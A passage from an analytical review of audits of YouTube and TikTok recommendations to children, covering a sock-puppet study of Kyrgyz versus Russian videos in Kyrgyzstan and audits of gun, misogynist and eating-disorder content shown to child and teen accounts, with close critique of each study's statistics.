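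The team makes a stronger claim in its summary, writing that children will encounter more Russian than Kyrgyz whether they search or browse, even after showing a clear preference for Kyrgyz. The search results support part of this claim, but the browsing results don't, at least in the tests the team published.

The team took its search terms from May 2023 and submitted the paper in May 2025 but did not date the runs in between, so the data are between one and a half and three and a half years old. In 2025, YouTube's engineers described how they use Gemini to shortlist videos, so the audit may have measured an older recommender than the one children use now.

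### A new visitor's homepage

The three experiments are based on the three ways the team had seen children in Bishkek find videos: picking from the homepage, searching, and tapping on suggestions while browsing. The first used 464 new-user sock puppets, half in Bishkek and half in Kochkor, a village 200 km to the southeast. Each saved the top six videos on its homepage.

In Bishkek, 66.2% of people are ethnic Kyrgyz and 23.2% are native Russian speakers. In the region around Kochkor, the figures are 99.2% and 0.06%. If YouTube matched its recommendations to the local language, the homepage in Kochkor would be almost entirely in Kyrgyz.

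In Bishkek, Kyrgyz and Russian tied, with an odds ratio of 0.998 and a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.15. Both were well ahead of English (odds ratio 1.91) and of other languages (1.55). In Kochkor, Russian was slightly ahead of Kyrgyz, with an odds ratio of 1.15, an interval from 1.00 to 1.32 and a p-value of 0.057. At that ratio, if 30% of the videos were Kyrgyz, about 33% would be Russian. I would call this another tie, though Escher and colleagues describe it as a slight priority for Russian. New visitors who open the page at the same hour probably see many of the same videos, so the 1,392 recommendations from each place carry less information than 1,392 independent ones would.

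The Russian and Kyrgyz shares of the homepage did not differ detectably between the capital and the village of Kochkor. One possible reason is that YouTube did not detect that the visitor was in Kochkor. An internet address often gives only a rough location, and a rural connection can appear to come from the capital. The team does not report checking where YouTube located either group.

Every browser listed Kyrgyz as its preferred language, so YouTube had a direct signal of language preference even if it got the village wrong. It still offered as much Russian as Kyrgyz.

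Whether an even split counts as steering depends on what you compare it with. It has a far larger share of Russian than everyday speech in Kochkor, but probably a larger share of Kyrgyz than all the videos uploaded in the two languages.

### What search returns

For the second experiment, the team used Google Trends, a public tool that shows popular searches by country. They collected the top and trending YouTube searches in Kyrgyzstan over four periods, from the last 30 days to the last five years. They treated the 59 terms that appeared only in Google's "Children's Interests" category as children's terms and the 85 that appeared only in the general list as adults' terms, and dropped the 17 that appeared in both. To check the children's terms, they compared them with searches they had seen in families or found in device histories, and confirmed 35 of the 59.

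Sock puppets in Bishkek then searched for each of the 144 terms in its original form, in Russian, and in Kyrgyz, for a total of 432 searches. Each sock puppet ran one search and saved the top ten results.

With the original wording, the children's terms returned mostly videos in Russian, while the adults' terms returned a mix, including many videos in Kazakh and Uzbek. These results fairly reflect what popular searches return, but they are weak evidence of steering because 71.1% of the children's terms were in Russian, compared with 30.6% of the adults'. Google also counts searches by everyone in the country, so Russian-speaking households, which are common in Bishkek, may account for much of the children's list.

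The team therefore looked at all three versions of each term together, so that there were equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz searches. Children's terms still returned more Russian than adults' terms (odds ratio 1.51, interval 1.37 to 1.68), slightly more English (1.27) and far less Kyrgyz (0.12, interval 0.07 to 0.20). An odds ratio of 0.12 could mean a drop from 60% to 15% or from 20% to 3%, both of which would be large.

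Escher and colleagues interpret this as YouTube responding to children's interests with more Russian. Their published word lists suggest another interpretation, because the two lists contain searches for different things, not the same searches translated.

Four of the children's terms concern *Masha and the Bear*, a Russian cartoon series. Others name Russian folk tales and characters, such as Kolobok, Teremok, Baba Yaga and the Little Humpbacked Horse, and one is "Russian fairy tales". Six of the adults' terms specify Kyrgyz material, among them "songs in Kyrgyz" and "Kyrgyz film". Someone who searches for "Russian fairy tales" or "songs in Kyrgyz" wants the same material whether they type the term in Russian or in Kyrgyz.

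Part of the gap between children and adults reflects what is popular with children in Kyrgyzstan, and the experiment can't show how large that part is. The lists of search terms are also rough. "Cartoon" and "Masha Bear" ended up among the adults' terms because Google hadn't put them in its children's category, which probably makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. A cleaner test would be to search for shows dubbed in both Kyrgyz and Russian and see which version YouTube puts first.

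The team's next comparison is cleaner because it leaves out the distinction between children and adults and tests only how the language of the search affects the results. Of the 144 search terms, 92 differ between Russian and Kyrgyz. The other 52, which the team calls bivalent, look the same in both languages, such as "Harry Potter" and "TikTok", which both spell with the same Cyrillic letters.

| Form of the search | Terms | Results |
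|---|---|---|
| Russian wording | 92 | more Russian videos than any other language |
| Kyrgyz wording | 92 | more Kyrgyz videos than any other language |
| Same in both languages | 52 | more Russian than Kyrgyz, odds ratio 4.81 (interval 3.53 to 6.56) |

In the middle row, a child who searches in recognisable Kyrgyz gets mainly Kyrgyz videos, so YouTube's search can tell the languages apart and has Kyrgyz videos to show.

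The last row is the audit's strongest evidence of a tilt toward Russian. If 15% of the results for these terms were Kyrgyz, an odds ratio of 4.81 would make about 46% of them Russian, even though the searches came from Bishkek and the browsers' preferred language was set to Kyrgyz. But only 15 of the 52 terms come from the children's list. The other 37 are general searches such as "tractor", "karaoke" and "waltz", so the result applies more to searches in Kyrgyzstan generally than to children's searches.

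Escher and colleagues suggest that YouTube's search treats these terms as if they were not Kyrgyz. It may instead make no guess about the language and rank whatever people watch most, which for Harry Potter will usually be a Russian video. A child gets Russian either way, but the remedy would differ. The team proposes that YouTube use a searcher's location to put local-language results first. That would help Kyrgyz-speaking families but inconvenience many others in Bishkek, where nearly a quarter of people are native Russian speakers. The team also proposes a setting that lets each family choose its languages, which avoids this problem.

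Even a search in Kyrgyz can return more Russian videos because of how people type it. The Kyrgyz alphabet has three letters that Russian lacks (ң, ө and ү), but keyboards in Kyrgyzstan use the Russian layout, and typing the extra letters takes a long press or a shortcut. Many people substitute the nearest Russian letter. The team tested 25 search terms with both spellings. The Russian-letter spellings returned, on average, 1.12 more Russian videos and 1.00 fewer Kyrgyz ones in the top ten.

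That effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The p-values are 0.039 for Russian and 0.019 for Kyrgyz, and only the Kyrgyz result would remain significant after the usual correction for two tests. The paper reports effect sizes of 2.18 and −2.5 as Cohen's d, which measures differences in standard deviations, so these would be enormous effects. Those numbers match the t statistics from the same tests, so someone probably put them in the wrong column. The means and intervals imply moderate effects of about 0.44 and 0.5. At least four of the retyped terms also lose a doubled letter, for example "карду" for "каардуу" (formidable), so some of the terms YouTube received contained a second misspelling.

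### After ten Kyrgyz cartoons

Search results depend on what a child types. The third experiment tested what YouTube recommends to a child who has already been watching videos in Kyrgyz, which is closer to what the caregivers feared. After watching the ten seed videos, each sock puppet took its eight-step random walk.

At every step, YouTube recommended more Russian content than anything else to the Russian-child persona and more Kyrgyz content than anything else to the Kyrgyz-adult persona. It can therefore build a filter bubble in Kyrgyz, at least for adults.

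For the Kyrgyz-child persona, by contrast, Kyrgyz was the most common language at the first step. By the eighth, the odds of an English video were 1.75 times those of a Kyrgyz one, and the odds of a video without words were 1.60 times as high. In a second batch of 36 Kyrgyz-child trials, run for the device experiment, the odds of a Kyrgyz video fell by about two-thirds between the first and last steps (odds ratio 0.33, interval 0.21 to 0.53).

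I am fairly confident that the drop is real. Its interval is far from 1, and it would probably survive a correction for clustering within trials, which the printed models leave out. Kyrgyz clearly lost its lead, but the claim that English and wordless videos overtook it is less secure. The p-values, 0.0105 and 0.034, fit the printed intervals only if they have not been adjusted for the number of comparisons, and both are above the corrected threshold of 0.005.

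These results do not show the child drifting into Russian, and the team reports no test in which Russian overtakes Kyrgyz for this persona at any step. The team still concludes that YouTube persistently treats such children as a Russian- or English-speaking audience. For the children who had watched Kyrgyz, "English-speaking" fits much better than "Russian-speaking". A parent worried about Russian might not mind a wordless cartoon, although it teaches no Kyrgyz.

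The paper claims that a child who has watched Kyrgyz cartoons is likely to see fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new user YouTube knows nothing about. But the figures for the two groups come from different experiments on different parts of YouTube. The new users saw only one homepage, while the child personas moved through a mix of homepages and suggestions beside videos, and every video they opened changed their history. The paper reports no statistical test comparing the two groups.

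The audit lacks a sock puppet with no seed videos that takes the same eight random steps. If its Kyrgyz share also fell, the walk would explain part of the drop. If the share held steady, the claim would be much better supported. Adding this fifth persona would have taken perhaps 45 more trials.

Random clicking cannot be the whole explanation, because the Kyrgyz adults also clicked at random and stayed in Kyrgyz. The children's seed videos, or the videos YouTube connects to them, must differ in some way. The recommender learns partly from which videos the same people watch, and small children worldwide watch the same wordless and English cartoons, while few Kyrgyz films have an international audience. D Billions, a children's group from Bishkek, may contribute to the effect. Its main channel was the 35th most viewed on YouTube when the team looked, and it also runs a Kyrgyz-language channel.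 YouTube could easily recommend the main channel to a child who starts on the Kyrgyz one. This is a guess, but anyone with the list of recommended channels could check it.

The sock puppets also reached YouTube differently from real children. They used Firefox on a computer, without an account, while the team's fieldwork found families sharing phones and smart TVs. The audit covered the homepage, search, autoplay and the sidebar, but not the Shorts feed. No sock puppet signed in as a child, a choice the team defended by citing earlier audits in which account age made no significant difference. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2024), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, also found no conclusive evidence that an account's age or gender changed the kind of content YouTube recommended. Neither result shows what YouTube would recommend to a supervised account, because that account's filters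 remove videos before YouTube ranks them, and small Kyrgyz channels might pass through those filters at a different rate from large Russian ones.

### Sharing a phone

The second half of the browsing experiment tested the effect of sharing a phone, which parents could change. Some sock puppets imitated a shared phone by playing the adult videos before the children's ones. Others played only the children's videos, like a child with a separate phone.

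There should be six groups here: two kinds of child alone, and each kind of child after each kind of adult. The paper gives trial counts for only five. It describes 29 trials of "a device shared between a Kyrgyz adult persona" without saying which child used it afterwards. The missing count can be worked out from the audit's total of 26,016 recommendations. Subtracting those from the homepages, the 432 searches, the first browsing experiment and the five reported groups leaves 2,016, which is exactly 42 trials at 48 recommendations per trial. This assumes that the total leaves out the extra keyboard searches, but an exact fit is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is still unknown which child belongs to the 29 trials and which to the 42.

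| Watched before browsing | Trials | What happened to Kyrgyz recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz child only | 36 | odds at step 8 were a third of those at step 1 |
| Russian child only | 38 | fewer than for the same child after a Kyrgyz adult |
| Kyrgyz adult, then Kyrgyz child | 29 or 42 | ahead of Russian and English at every step |
| Kyrgyz adult, then Russian child | 42 or 29 | higher at every step than for the Russian child alone |
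| Russian adult, then Kyrgyz child | 35 | in a chart, with no test in the text |
| Russian adult, then Russian child | 34 | in a chart, with no test in the text |

The audit's most useful finding is the gain from having an adult watch Kyrgyz videos first. The gain held even when the child then watched Russian cartoons (p < 0.001 at all eight steps).

I would put less weight on the finding that the drop disappears when a Kyrgyz child shares with a Kyrgyz adult. Escher and colleagues report no significant drop in that group, but the p-value was 0.063. A significant drop in one group and a not-quite-significant drop in another don't establish that the two groups differ. That would require comparing the two drops directly.

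It is also unclear whether sharing a device caused the effect. The sock puppets on shared devices had watched twenty videos, and the others had watched ten. When the adult watched Kyrgyz videos, the shared device had ten extra Kyrgyz videos in its history, of a kind that already leads YouTube to recommend more Kyrgyz videos. Nobody tested a child who watched twenty Kyrgyz cartoons alone, or ten cartoons and a few Kyrgyz films.

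Many of the 20 videos that YouTube recommended most often to the Kyrgyz pairs on shared devices were Kyrgyz-language movies. The team argues that these would appeal to children, since "movie" is a popular search in both the children's and the general category. That's a reasonable guess for a twelve-year-old but doubtful for a four-year-old, and an adult's history can also bring up films that a parent wouldn't want a child to see.

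### Is there enough Kyrgyz to recommend?

YouTube has many Kyrgyz children's videos it could recommend. Escher and colleagues added up the length of every video on two channels that caregivers often mentioned, the state channel Balastan and UNICEF Kyrgyzstan, and got more than 1,300 hours. A child who watched for an hour a day would need over three and a half years to finish them. Those two channels accounted for only about 20% of the Kyrgyz children's videos that turned up in the audit, and the Kyrgyz channel of D Billions alone lists more than 600 videos.

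YouTube had enough Kyrgyz cartoons to fill a Kyrgyz child's recommendations for years, particularly since small children happily watch the same video many times. A simple shortage of Kyrgyz videos therefore doesn't explain the Russian recommendations.

The 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz video on two channels don't rule out the possibility that YouTube recommends Russian videos because there are more of them and people watch them more. A recommender ranks each candidate against all the others, so a Kyrgyz cartoon with a few thousand views competes with Russian ones that may have hundreds of millions. Testing this explanation would require knowing how many Kyrgyz videos there are compared with Russian and English ones, and how much people watch them.

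The team's second argument is that if supply drove the results, most recommendations would be in English, the most common upload language on YouTube. This rules out only a recommender that copies the world's uploads in proportion, which nobody proposed. A recommender that weighs what people in the region watch would still recommend plenty of Russian videos in Bishkek. For the Kyrgyz-child persona, English was the most common language by the last step, which weakens the argument.

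The supply of videos could in principle be measured better. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, drew a large random sample of YouTube videos and used language-detection software to compare the platform in English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian. A similar sample of Kyrgyz children's videos would let researchers estimate what a supply-driven recommender should offer.

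Escher and colleagues concede that the proportion of videos in each language, or their popularity, may explain the recommendations, but they argue that this would not excuse YouTube. They quote a 2021 YouTube blog post saying that the company's responsibility to its users and to society can override signals such as clicks and watch time. YouTube already limits some kinds of repeated recommendations to teenagers, so it could decide to favour Kyrgyz for Kyrgyz children. I think this argument is right as far as it goes, but it moves the disagreement from what YouTube does to what it owes speakers of a small language, which no audit can settle. The paper includes no reply from YouTube to the findings.

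### The 2.7% figure

The audit's research assistants also recorded the apparent ethnicity of the people in each video. Of the 4,424 videos with Russian in them, 2.7% (about 119) showed ethnic Kyrgyz people.

By the paper's counts, ethnic Kyrgyz people appeared in 1,378 of the 10,741 different videos, or about 13%, and 90.3% of those 1,378 were in Kyrgyz. The 2.7% is neither this 13% nor the share of all recommended videos that were in Kyrgyz.

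The team wanted the number to check whether Russian recommendations might still show children their own culture, as they could if Kyrgyz creators made most of the Russian-language videos. At 2.7%, that is rare. Many of the videos are cartoons, where ethnicity has to be judged from costume and drawing style (Masha wears Russian folk dress), and the paper reports an agreement score for the language labels but not for the ethnicity labels. The videos also come from every experiment, including the adult personas and the searches in Russian, so the figure doesn't describe what a child who watches Kyrgyz cartoons would see.

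### From recommendations to speech, and to other countries

Escher and colleagues also argue that YouTube contributes to language shift, in which children stop using their parents' language. They connect the audit with their earlier fieldwork, in which children repeated Russian phrases from videos. The audit itself can show only that YouTube offered Russian-language videos, not that the videos changed which language children use, because sock puppets can't learn to speak.

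Children in Kyrgyzstan have many reasons besides YouTube to speak Russian. It is an official language, and many adults consider it necessary for a good job. Azattyk, Radio Free Europe's Kyrgyz service, reported in *Балдар орусча сүйлөп, эне тилин унута баштады* (roughly, "Children have started speaking Russian and forgetting their mother tongue") that about 147,000 children had started school that year, 40% of them in Russian-language classes. Demand for such schools remains strong in Bishkek and other large cities. Children in these classes will often search YouTube in Russian and get Russian results. In that case the platform reinforces a choice the family had already made, which is a problem for the Kyrgyz language but a different one from YouTube steering a Kyrgyz-speaking child toward Russian.

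The team also tried to repeat the audit in Haiti, Algeria and Ukraine. In Algeria, they expected French to play the role that Russian plays in Kyrgyzstan, but YouTube most often recommended recitations of chapters of the Quran. They decided they couldn't interpret this without knowing what Algerian families worry about, and they now advise researchers to talk to a community before choosing what to measure.

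The paper was right to report this failure, and I would draw one more conclusion from it. The paper's broad claim is that platforms can amplify the language of a former empire, but in Algeria that language didn't come first. This was one informal attempt with no published numbers, so it is weak evidence against the claim. But it fits the idea that recommendations follow what people in a country already watch, whatever the language. Children's entertainment in Kyrgyzstan is largely in Russian, while religious recordings seem to be a large part of what people in Algeria use YouTube for.

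### Advice to parents

The team's first suggestion is that families share a device instead of buying each child a phone. The experiment supports this when an adult in the family mostly watches videos in Kyrgyz. The team reports no benefit from sharing with an adult who watches in Russian, and there is no reason to expect one. In Bishkek, where adults often mix the two languages, parents may need to check their own watch history before handing over the phone.

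Judging by the 92 pairs, translating a child's request into Kyrgyz before searching should work for most terms. It won't help with the roughly one in four children's terms that look the same in both languages. Adults in Kyrgyzstan already get around this by naming the language, as in the popular search "кыргызча кино" ("movie in Kyrgyz"). Adding "кыргызча" to "Harry Potter" might do the same for a child. The team tested neither this nor the quality of the Kyrgyz results, and a Kyrgyz search for *Frozen* may return a Kyrgyz video that isn't the film the child wanted.

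Typing with the full Kyrgyz alphabet adds perhaps one more Kyrgyz video to the top ten. It takes only a long press on a few keys, so it's worth doing, but only for someone old enough to spell.

One family in the fieldwork tried the seemingly simpler fix of blocking Russian channels, and their children ended up watching almost entirely in English. The Kyrgyz-child sock puppets also shifted toward English, even though no channels were blocked.

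The team's last suggestion is to bypass the recommender with playlists of Kyrgyz videos that parents can share with each other. They didn't test this, but it hardly needs testing. The 1,300 hours of video on Balastan and UNICEF Kyrgyzstan are enough to start with. When a playlist ends, YouTube goes back to choosing the videos, so parents who rely on one should make it long and turn autoplay off.

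## Audits of violent, sexual and other unsuitable content shown to child accounts

Most audits of unsuitable content are simpler than the Kyrgyz one. Researchers open an account with a child's age, or use a clean browser to play what a child might watch, and count the violent, sexual or otherwise harmful videos that YouTube recommends. Finding even one proves that YouTube's filters let it through. But researchers can't tell from a count alone whether YouTube recommends more of these videos to children than to adults, or whether the account's own viewing caused those recommendations. To find out, they need a second account that differs in one respect, or an earlier test that they ran the same way.

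The results depend as much on the coding rules as on the accounts. "Harmful" can mean a starvation diet in one audit and a comedian's joke about revolutions in another, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a worse feed. Nonprofits that want stricter rules for platforms ran several of these audits, and their own staff did much of the labelling.

### Counts without a comparison

Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues studied thumbnails, the still images that advertise videos. They searched YouTube for terms popular with children, such as "memes", "Minecraft" and "Fortnite", and saved the thumbnails that YouTube offered at the end of each video. According to the university's account of the 2024 study, Mostafavi's *Children often exposed to problematic clickbait during YouTube searches*, more than half of the 2,880 thumbnails carried "shocking,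 dramatic or outrageous" messages. Slightly under a third showed violence, peril or pranks, and 29% had creepy or disturbing images.

Those shares add up to more than 100%, so a thumbnail could fall into more than one category, and one category combines pranks with violence. The researchers also had no thumbnails from adults' searches for comparison. Creators use loud images to win clicks from viewers of every age, so children may have seen nothing worse than anyone else. The study does show what a child searching for Minecraft has to scroll past. YouTube labels some videos as made for kids, but many young children look for games and funny videos without that label. Radesky accepts that a platform of YouTube's size can't have people review every suggestion.

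Tracking Exposed's *Non-logged-in children using YouTube* (2022) covers children who watch without an account. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, commissioned the audit. The researchers ran 100 clean browsers from British internet addresses to imitate boys and girls under 10 and aged 10 to 12. The browsers played about 500 videos to the end and collected about 2,000 recommendations and 1,200 adverts.

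YouTube quickly adapted its recommendations to the simulated children. One browser's homepage had no "for kids" videos at first, but seven out of twelve after a single Peppa Pig video. Among the real cartoons, the researchers also found adult-themed spoofs such as "Squid Game Peppa Pig". They write that these appeared "frequently" but give no count, so later audits cannot use this finding to check whether the problem has shrunk.

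Every advert the researchers inspected beside a "for kids" video carried a notice that YouTube had not personalised it, and they found no evidence that the notices were wrong. But many of these adverts linked to outside websites, some of which promoted gambling or violent games. In the YouTube Kids app, children can't click on adverts.

YouTube's terms in Britain set a minimum age of 13 for the main site, and the company directs families with younger children to YouTube Kids. Tracking Exposed cites figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, showing that only 40% of YouTube users aged three and four kept to the Kids app. In 2022, YouTube already had some protection for children on the main site. After several children's videos, it could tell the viewer it wasn't sure they were over 18, and it then turned off personalised adverts. It also required proof of age for videos rated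 over 18. Anyone repeating the audit now would start from an empty homepage.

A count of unsuitable videos is more useful when researchers also publish the total number they checked. *When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives both numbers for the restricted version of TikTok that American children under 13 get. The researchers labelled 485 different videos and found nine (about 2%) inappropriate, mostly for sexual content or swearing. They also found that 83% were not aimed at children under the definition in American children's privacy law. They worry that bored children will lie about their age to reach the ordinary app. A similar total for Tracking Exposed's spoof cartoons would have let a later team measure progress.

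### Following the recommendations or ignoring them

The Tech Transparency Project, an American nonprofit that investigates technology companies, opened four accounts in boys' names, two with an age of nine and two with an age of 14. It linked the nine-year-olds' accounts to a parent's account. The researchers had each account play at least 100 gaming videos three times each and like them all. The nine-year-olds' videos featured games such as Roblox and Lego Star Wars, while the 14-year-olds' videos mostly featured shooting games.

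For 30 days in November 2022, the researchers logged the videos on each account's homepage. At each age, one account watched 50 of the recommended videos and the other watched none. The counts of real-gun videos come from the Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube Leads Young Gamers to Videos of Guns, School Shootings*, published in May 2023.

| Account | Watched 50 recommended videos | Ignored the recommendations |
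|---|---|---|
| Age 9 | 382 (about 13 a day) | 34 (about 1 a day) |
| Age 14 | 1,325 (about 44 a day) | 172 (about 6 a day) |

The accounts that followed recommendations got 11 times as many gun videos at age nine and almost eight times as many at 14. Gaps this large probably reflect a real response to the viewing, but their size is hard to interpret. The researchers don't say how they chose the 50 videos. If they picked mostly gun videos, YouTube was giving the accounts more of what they had watched. They also report no totals beyond "thousands" of recommendations per account, so the gun videos' share is unknown. Each figure comes from a single account, and the researchers ran no identical accounts to measure how much their results would differ.

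The counts also include repeats. YouTube recommended one video, of a large rifle fired at a model of a human head, 22 times to the older boy who followed recommendations. The researchers acknowledge that this video didn't appear to break YouTube's rules. The category was broad, covering product reviews and how-to guides as well as shooting, but it left out footage of gun crime and school shootings, which the researchers counted separately.

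The most troubling result, in the table's right-hand column, is that a nine-year-old's account linked to a parent's still got about one real-gun video a day, though it had watched only gaming videos and ignored everything YouTube suggested. The table can't show that YouTube treats 14-year-olds worse than nine-year-olds, because the older boys had watched videos of shooting games. It also can't show that watching gaming videos leads to recommendations of gun videos, because no account watched something else, such as football, for comparison.

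Some individual videos are stronger evidence than the totals. YouTube recommended scenes of school shootings to the 14-year-olds' accounts, as well as a video on converting a pistol to automatic fire. YouTube's rules ban such instructions, and it later removed the video, but the same channel had uploaded a similar one within two weeks. YouTube also recommended a film about the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer to both nine-year-olds' accounts. YouTube's own film channel had listed it as PG, although it was rated R (under-17s need an adult with them), so any filter that relied on the listed rating would have let it through.

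Google defended its recommender in a brief to the US Supreme Court, writing that since 2019 YouTube's algorithms had not displayed borderline videos, such as gory horror clips, that come close to breaking the rules. The Tech Transparency Project's examples contradict that claim for November 2022. They don't show how often such videos reach children now, after four years of changes to the recommender and to the settings for children's accounts.

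### Eating-disorder videos in 2024 and 2026

Eating-disorder videos are the best case for tracking change because the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harm, tested for them twice. For *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), CCDH opened an American account for a fictional 13-year-old girl. Its researchers searched for 20 keywords linked to eating disorders, according to The Independent, opened a video, and saved the top ten recommendations beside it. They did this 100 times, clearing the account's history and cookies each time.

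The researchers judged that 344 of the 1,000 recommendations were harmful eating-disorder videos that broke YouTube's rules. Another 294 were about eating disorders or weight loss but didn't fall into that category. Of all 1,000, 50 involved self-harm or suicide. The researchers reported 100 of the harmful videos to YouTube, which took no visible action on 81.

The test can't support CCDH's description of YouTube pushing girls into a rabbit hole, because each simulated girl watched one video and the researchers couldn't see whether her recommendations got worse over time. The audit covered only the sidebar, so it mostly measured what YouTube pairs with eating-disorder content. No adult account watched the same videos, so the audit can't show whether YouTube gave the girls any extra protection. It still found a serious problem. After a simulated 13-year-old opened one eating-disorder video,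 an average of three of the next ten suggestions were also harmful.

In April 2023, before the test, YouTube widened its ban on videos that promote eating disorders or show behaviour viewers could imitate, and restricted some others to adults. It also announced, in *An updated approach to eating disorder-related content*, that panels linking to support services would appear beneath related videos. That year it also limited repeated recommendations to American teenagers, but those limits would do little in this test because the researchers wiped the history after every video.

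CCDH ran a similar test for the European Union in *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2025). Its July 2026 report, *Up Next*, tested recommendations to simulated 13-year-old girls in the US, the UK and the EU. Harmful eating-disorder videos had fallen from one in three recommendations to one in nine, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026).

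*YouTube still recommending eating disorder videos to teens, research finds* (2026), a BBC story republished by Citinewsroom, describes the British experiment. The researchers viewed ten videos about dieting and body image, then reviewed the next 100 that YouTube suggested. They labelled one in ten harmful, compared with one in four in the same experiment in 2024.

With 100 recommendations in each year, the fall from 25% to 10% has a margin of error of about 10 points if the recommendations are independent. But if ten were collected from beside each video, those ten would resemble one another. With the intraclass correlation of 0.3 used earlier as an illustration, the margin would grow to about 20 points. That is larger than the fall itself, so the British result alone is weak evidence of an improvement. The improvement is more believable because the American and European tests gave similar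 results.

The American result also makes it less clear that regulation caused the fall. Alexandra Johnson, a research manager at CCDH, told the BBC that the report shows regulation has an impact. Britain has required platforms to protect under-18s from such videos since July 2025, and the EU has its own rules, but the US has no comparable federal law. If harmful recommendations fell as much there, either YouTube applied changes made for Europe everywhere, or something else caused the fall. For example, YouTube's 2023 rules may have taken time to work.

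Google replied that it prohibits videos that encourage eating disorders or give instructions for them, but allows people to share stories of recovery. It removed the videos that CCDH identified. It also now shows expert-made videos to teenagers who search for topics such as depression or eating disorders. But none of the harmful videos in the British test had a support panel beneath them, although some of the milder diet videos did. YouTube's systems may not have recognised the harmful videos as being about eating disorders, which would explain both the missing panels and the failure to filter the videos out.

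Beat, a British eating-disorder charity, cites Ofcom research in which nearly one in four children aged 11 to 17 said they had seen eating-disorder content online. That share did not fall after the new duties began. The survey covers every platform, so YouTube could have improved while others did not.

CCDH, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, has since tested TikTok with accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. *Protect Kids from Online Harm* reports that by the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules. The researchers then made the accounts behave as if the boys were growing more anxious about their bodies, and recommendations of suicide and self-harm posts rose 19-fold. This before-and-after comparison is better than a single count, but it would be stronger with matching accounts that kept to their old behaviour, because a feed can change with time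 alone.

### Teenagers beside adults

In a four-part investigation, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed YouTube's recommendations to eight American accounts for a month (Gallagher 2024, *New research points to failures by YouTube in protecting children*). One part compared accounts posing as a 13-year-old boy and a 30-year-old man, which watched and subscribed to the same kind of male lifestyle channels. Neither account showed any interest in Andrew Tate, a misogynist influencer whom YouTube had banned in 2022. YouTube recommended 12 videos featuring Tate to the boy's account and 10 to the man's. The videos were still available because other accounts had reposted them.

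Gallagher concludes that YouTube doesn't seem to distinguish between teenagers and adults with the same interests, but the two counts of Tate videos are too small to establish that. Even if each recommendation were independent, the counts would be consistent with the boy getting anywhere from half to nearly three times as many Tate videos as the man. They do rule out a filter that keeps Tate away from 13-year-olds. The boy also got 67 videos from FreshandFit, a channel that often posts misogynist material, but he had subscribed to it, so those videos are weak evidence about YouTube's choices.

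Two accounts set up as 14-year-old gamers, a boy and a girl, had no adult account for comparison. YouTube recommended the girl's account a Minecraft video in which two characters popular with children hang from nooses. It recommended videos of gun tests and Minecraft videos with nude characters to both accounts. Some sexual thumbnails led to videos with nothing explicit, so the Michigan study's thumbnail counts are a poor guide to what children would see if they clicked.

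The most direct test of age on YouTube Shorts is *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, March 2026), which compared accounts aged 13 and 18 on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. It used eight YouTube accounts, two for each combination of age and behaviour. Four scrolled through 300 Shorts, watching each for about 20 seconds. The other four scrolled through 100, searched for neutral terms such as "football", scrolled through 100 more, searched for riskier terms such as "fasting", and scrolled through a last 100.

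The researchers compiled a list of harmful content categories from the platforms' rules. They labelled a video harmful if it fell into any of these categories, then rated its severity. The table gives the share of Shorts they labelled harmful.

| What the accounts did | Age 13 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolled through 300 Shorts, no searches | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Other accounts: first 100 Shorts, before any search | 7.0% | 7.0% |
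| Next 100, after neutral searches | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Last 100, after riskier searches | 10.5% | 9.5% |

Eltaher and colleagues emphasise the top row, in which YouTube appears to show 13-year-olds almost twice as much harmful content as adults. The second row shows no difference between the ages, although its accounts had done the same things up to that point. Over all three rounds, about 8% of the videos shown to accounts that searched were harmful at either age. The difference in the top row may therefore reflect the two particular accounts behind it, unless the ages differ only after the first 100 videos.

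The 6.8-point gap in the top row may also be due to chance. If the 600 videos for each age were independent, the gap's margin of error would be about 3.6 points. But they come from only two feeds of 300 videos each, and in feeds that large, an intraclass correlation of just 0.01 would double the margin to about 7.2 points, enough to include no difference.

Differences in labelling could also explain some of the gap. Each of four researchers managed a different set of accounts, so a strict labeller might have raised the count for one age. A second person checked only the videos that the first had called harmful, so any harmful videos that a lenient labeller missed would have gone uncounted.

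Most of the harmful videos were mild. The passive 13-year-old accounts received no high-severity videos, while the passive 18-year-old accounts received two. The low-severity examples include parodies of controversial podcasters and political comedy, which many parents wouldn't mind a 13-year-old seeing. The first harmful video appeared after about three minutes on the younger accounts and three and a half on the older ones, a difference of roughly one Short.

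YouTube asked for parental supervision when the researchers created the younger accounts. The researchers chose the least restrictive setting to imitate a child whose parents pay little attention, so the result doesn't describe children on stricter settings. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's earlier US test, YouTube had not required a parent's approval for teenagers.

Earlier audits of Shorts found much higher rates because they counted other kinds of content. Eltaher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Baker, Ging and Andreasen, who followed ten accounts of boys and young men on Shorts and TikTok. Misogynist, racist and anti-LGBTQ videos, among others they counted, made up 61.5% of recommendations on Shorts and 34.7% on TikTok. A 2020 study of videos for toddlers estimated a 3.5% chance of reaching an inappropriate one within ten recommendations. None of these figures is an estimate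 of what the typical child sees.

### Matched pairs on TikTok

The best-controlled comparison of minors and adults, *The DSA's Blind Spot*, concerns advertising on TikTok. It used pairs of accounts, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest, connected from Germany, and ran at the same time for an hour a day over ten days in December 2025. They watched, liked and saved videos that matched their interest and skipped the rest. Three pairs, one each for beauty, fitness and gaming, yielded 7,095 videos. The study dropped a fourth pair, interested in politics, because its labelling software handled political videos badly.

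A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, sorted the videos into ordinary ones, formal adverts that advertisers paid TikTok to show, and other promotional videos, such as influencers' brand deals. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand, and their labels for the type of advert matched the model's about 90% of the time.

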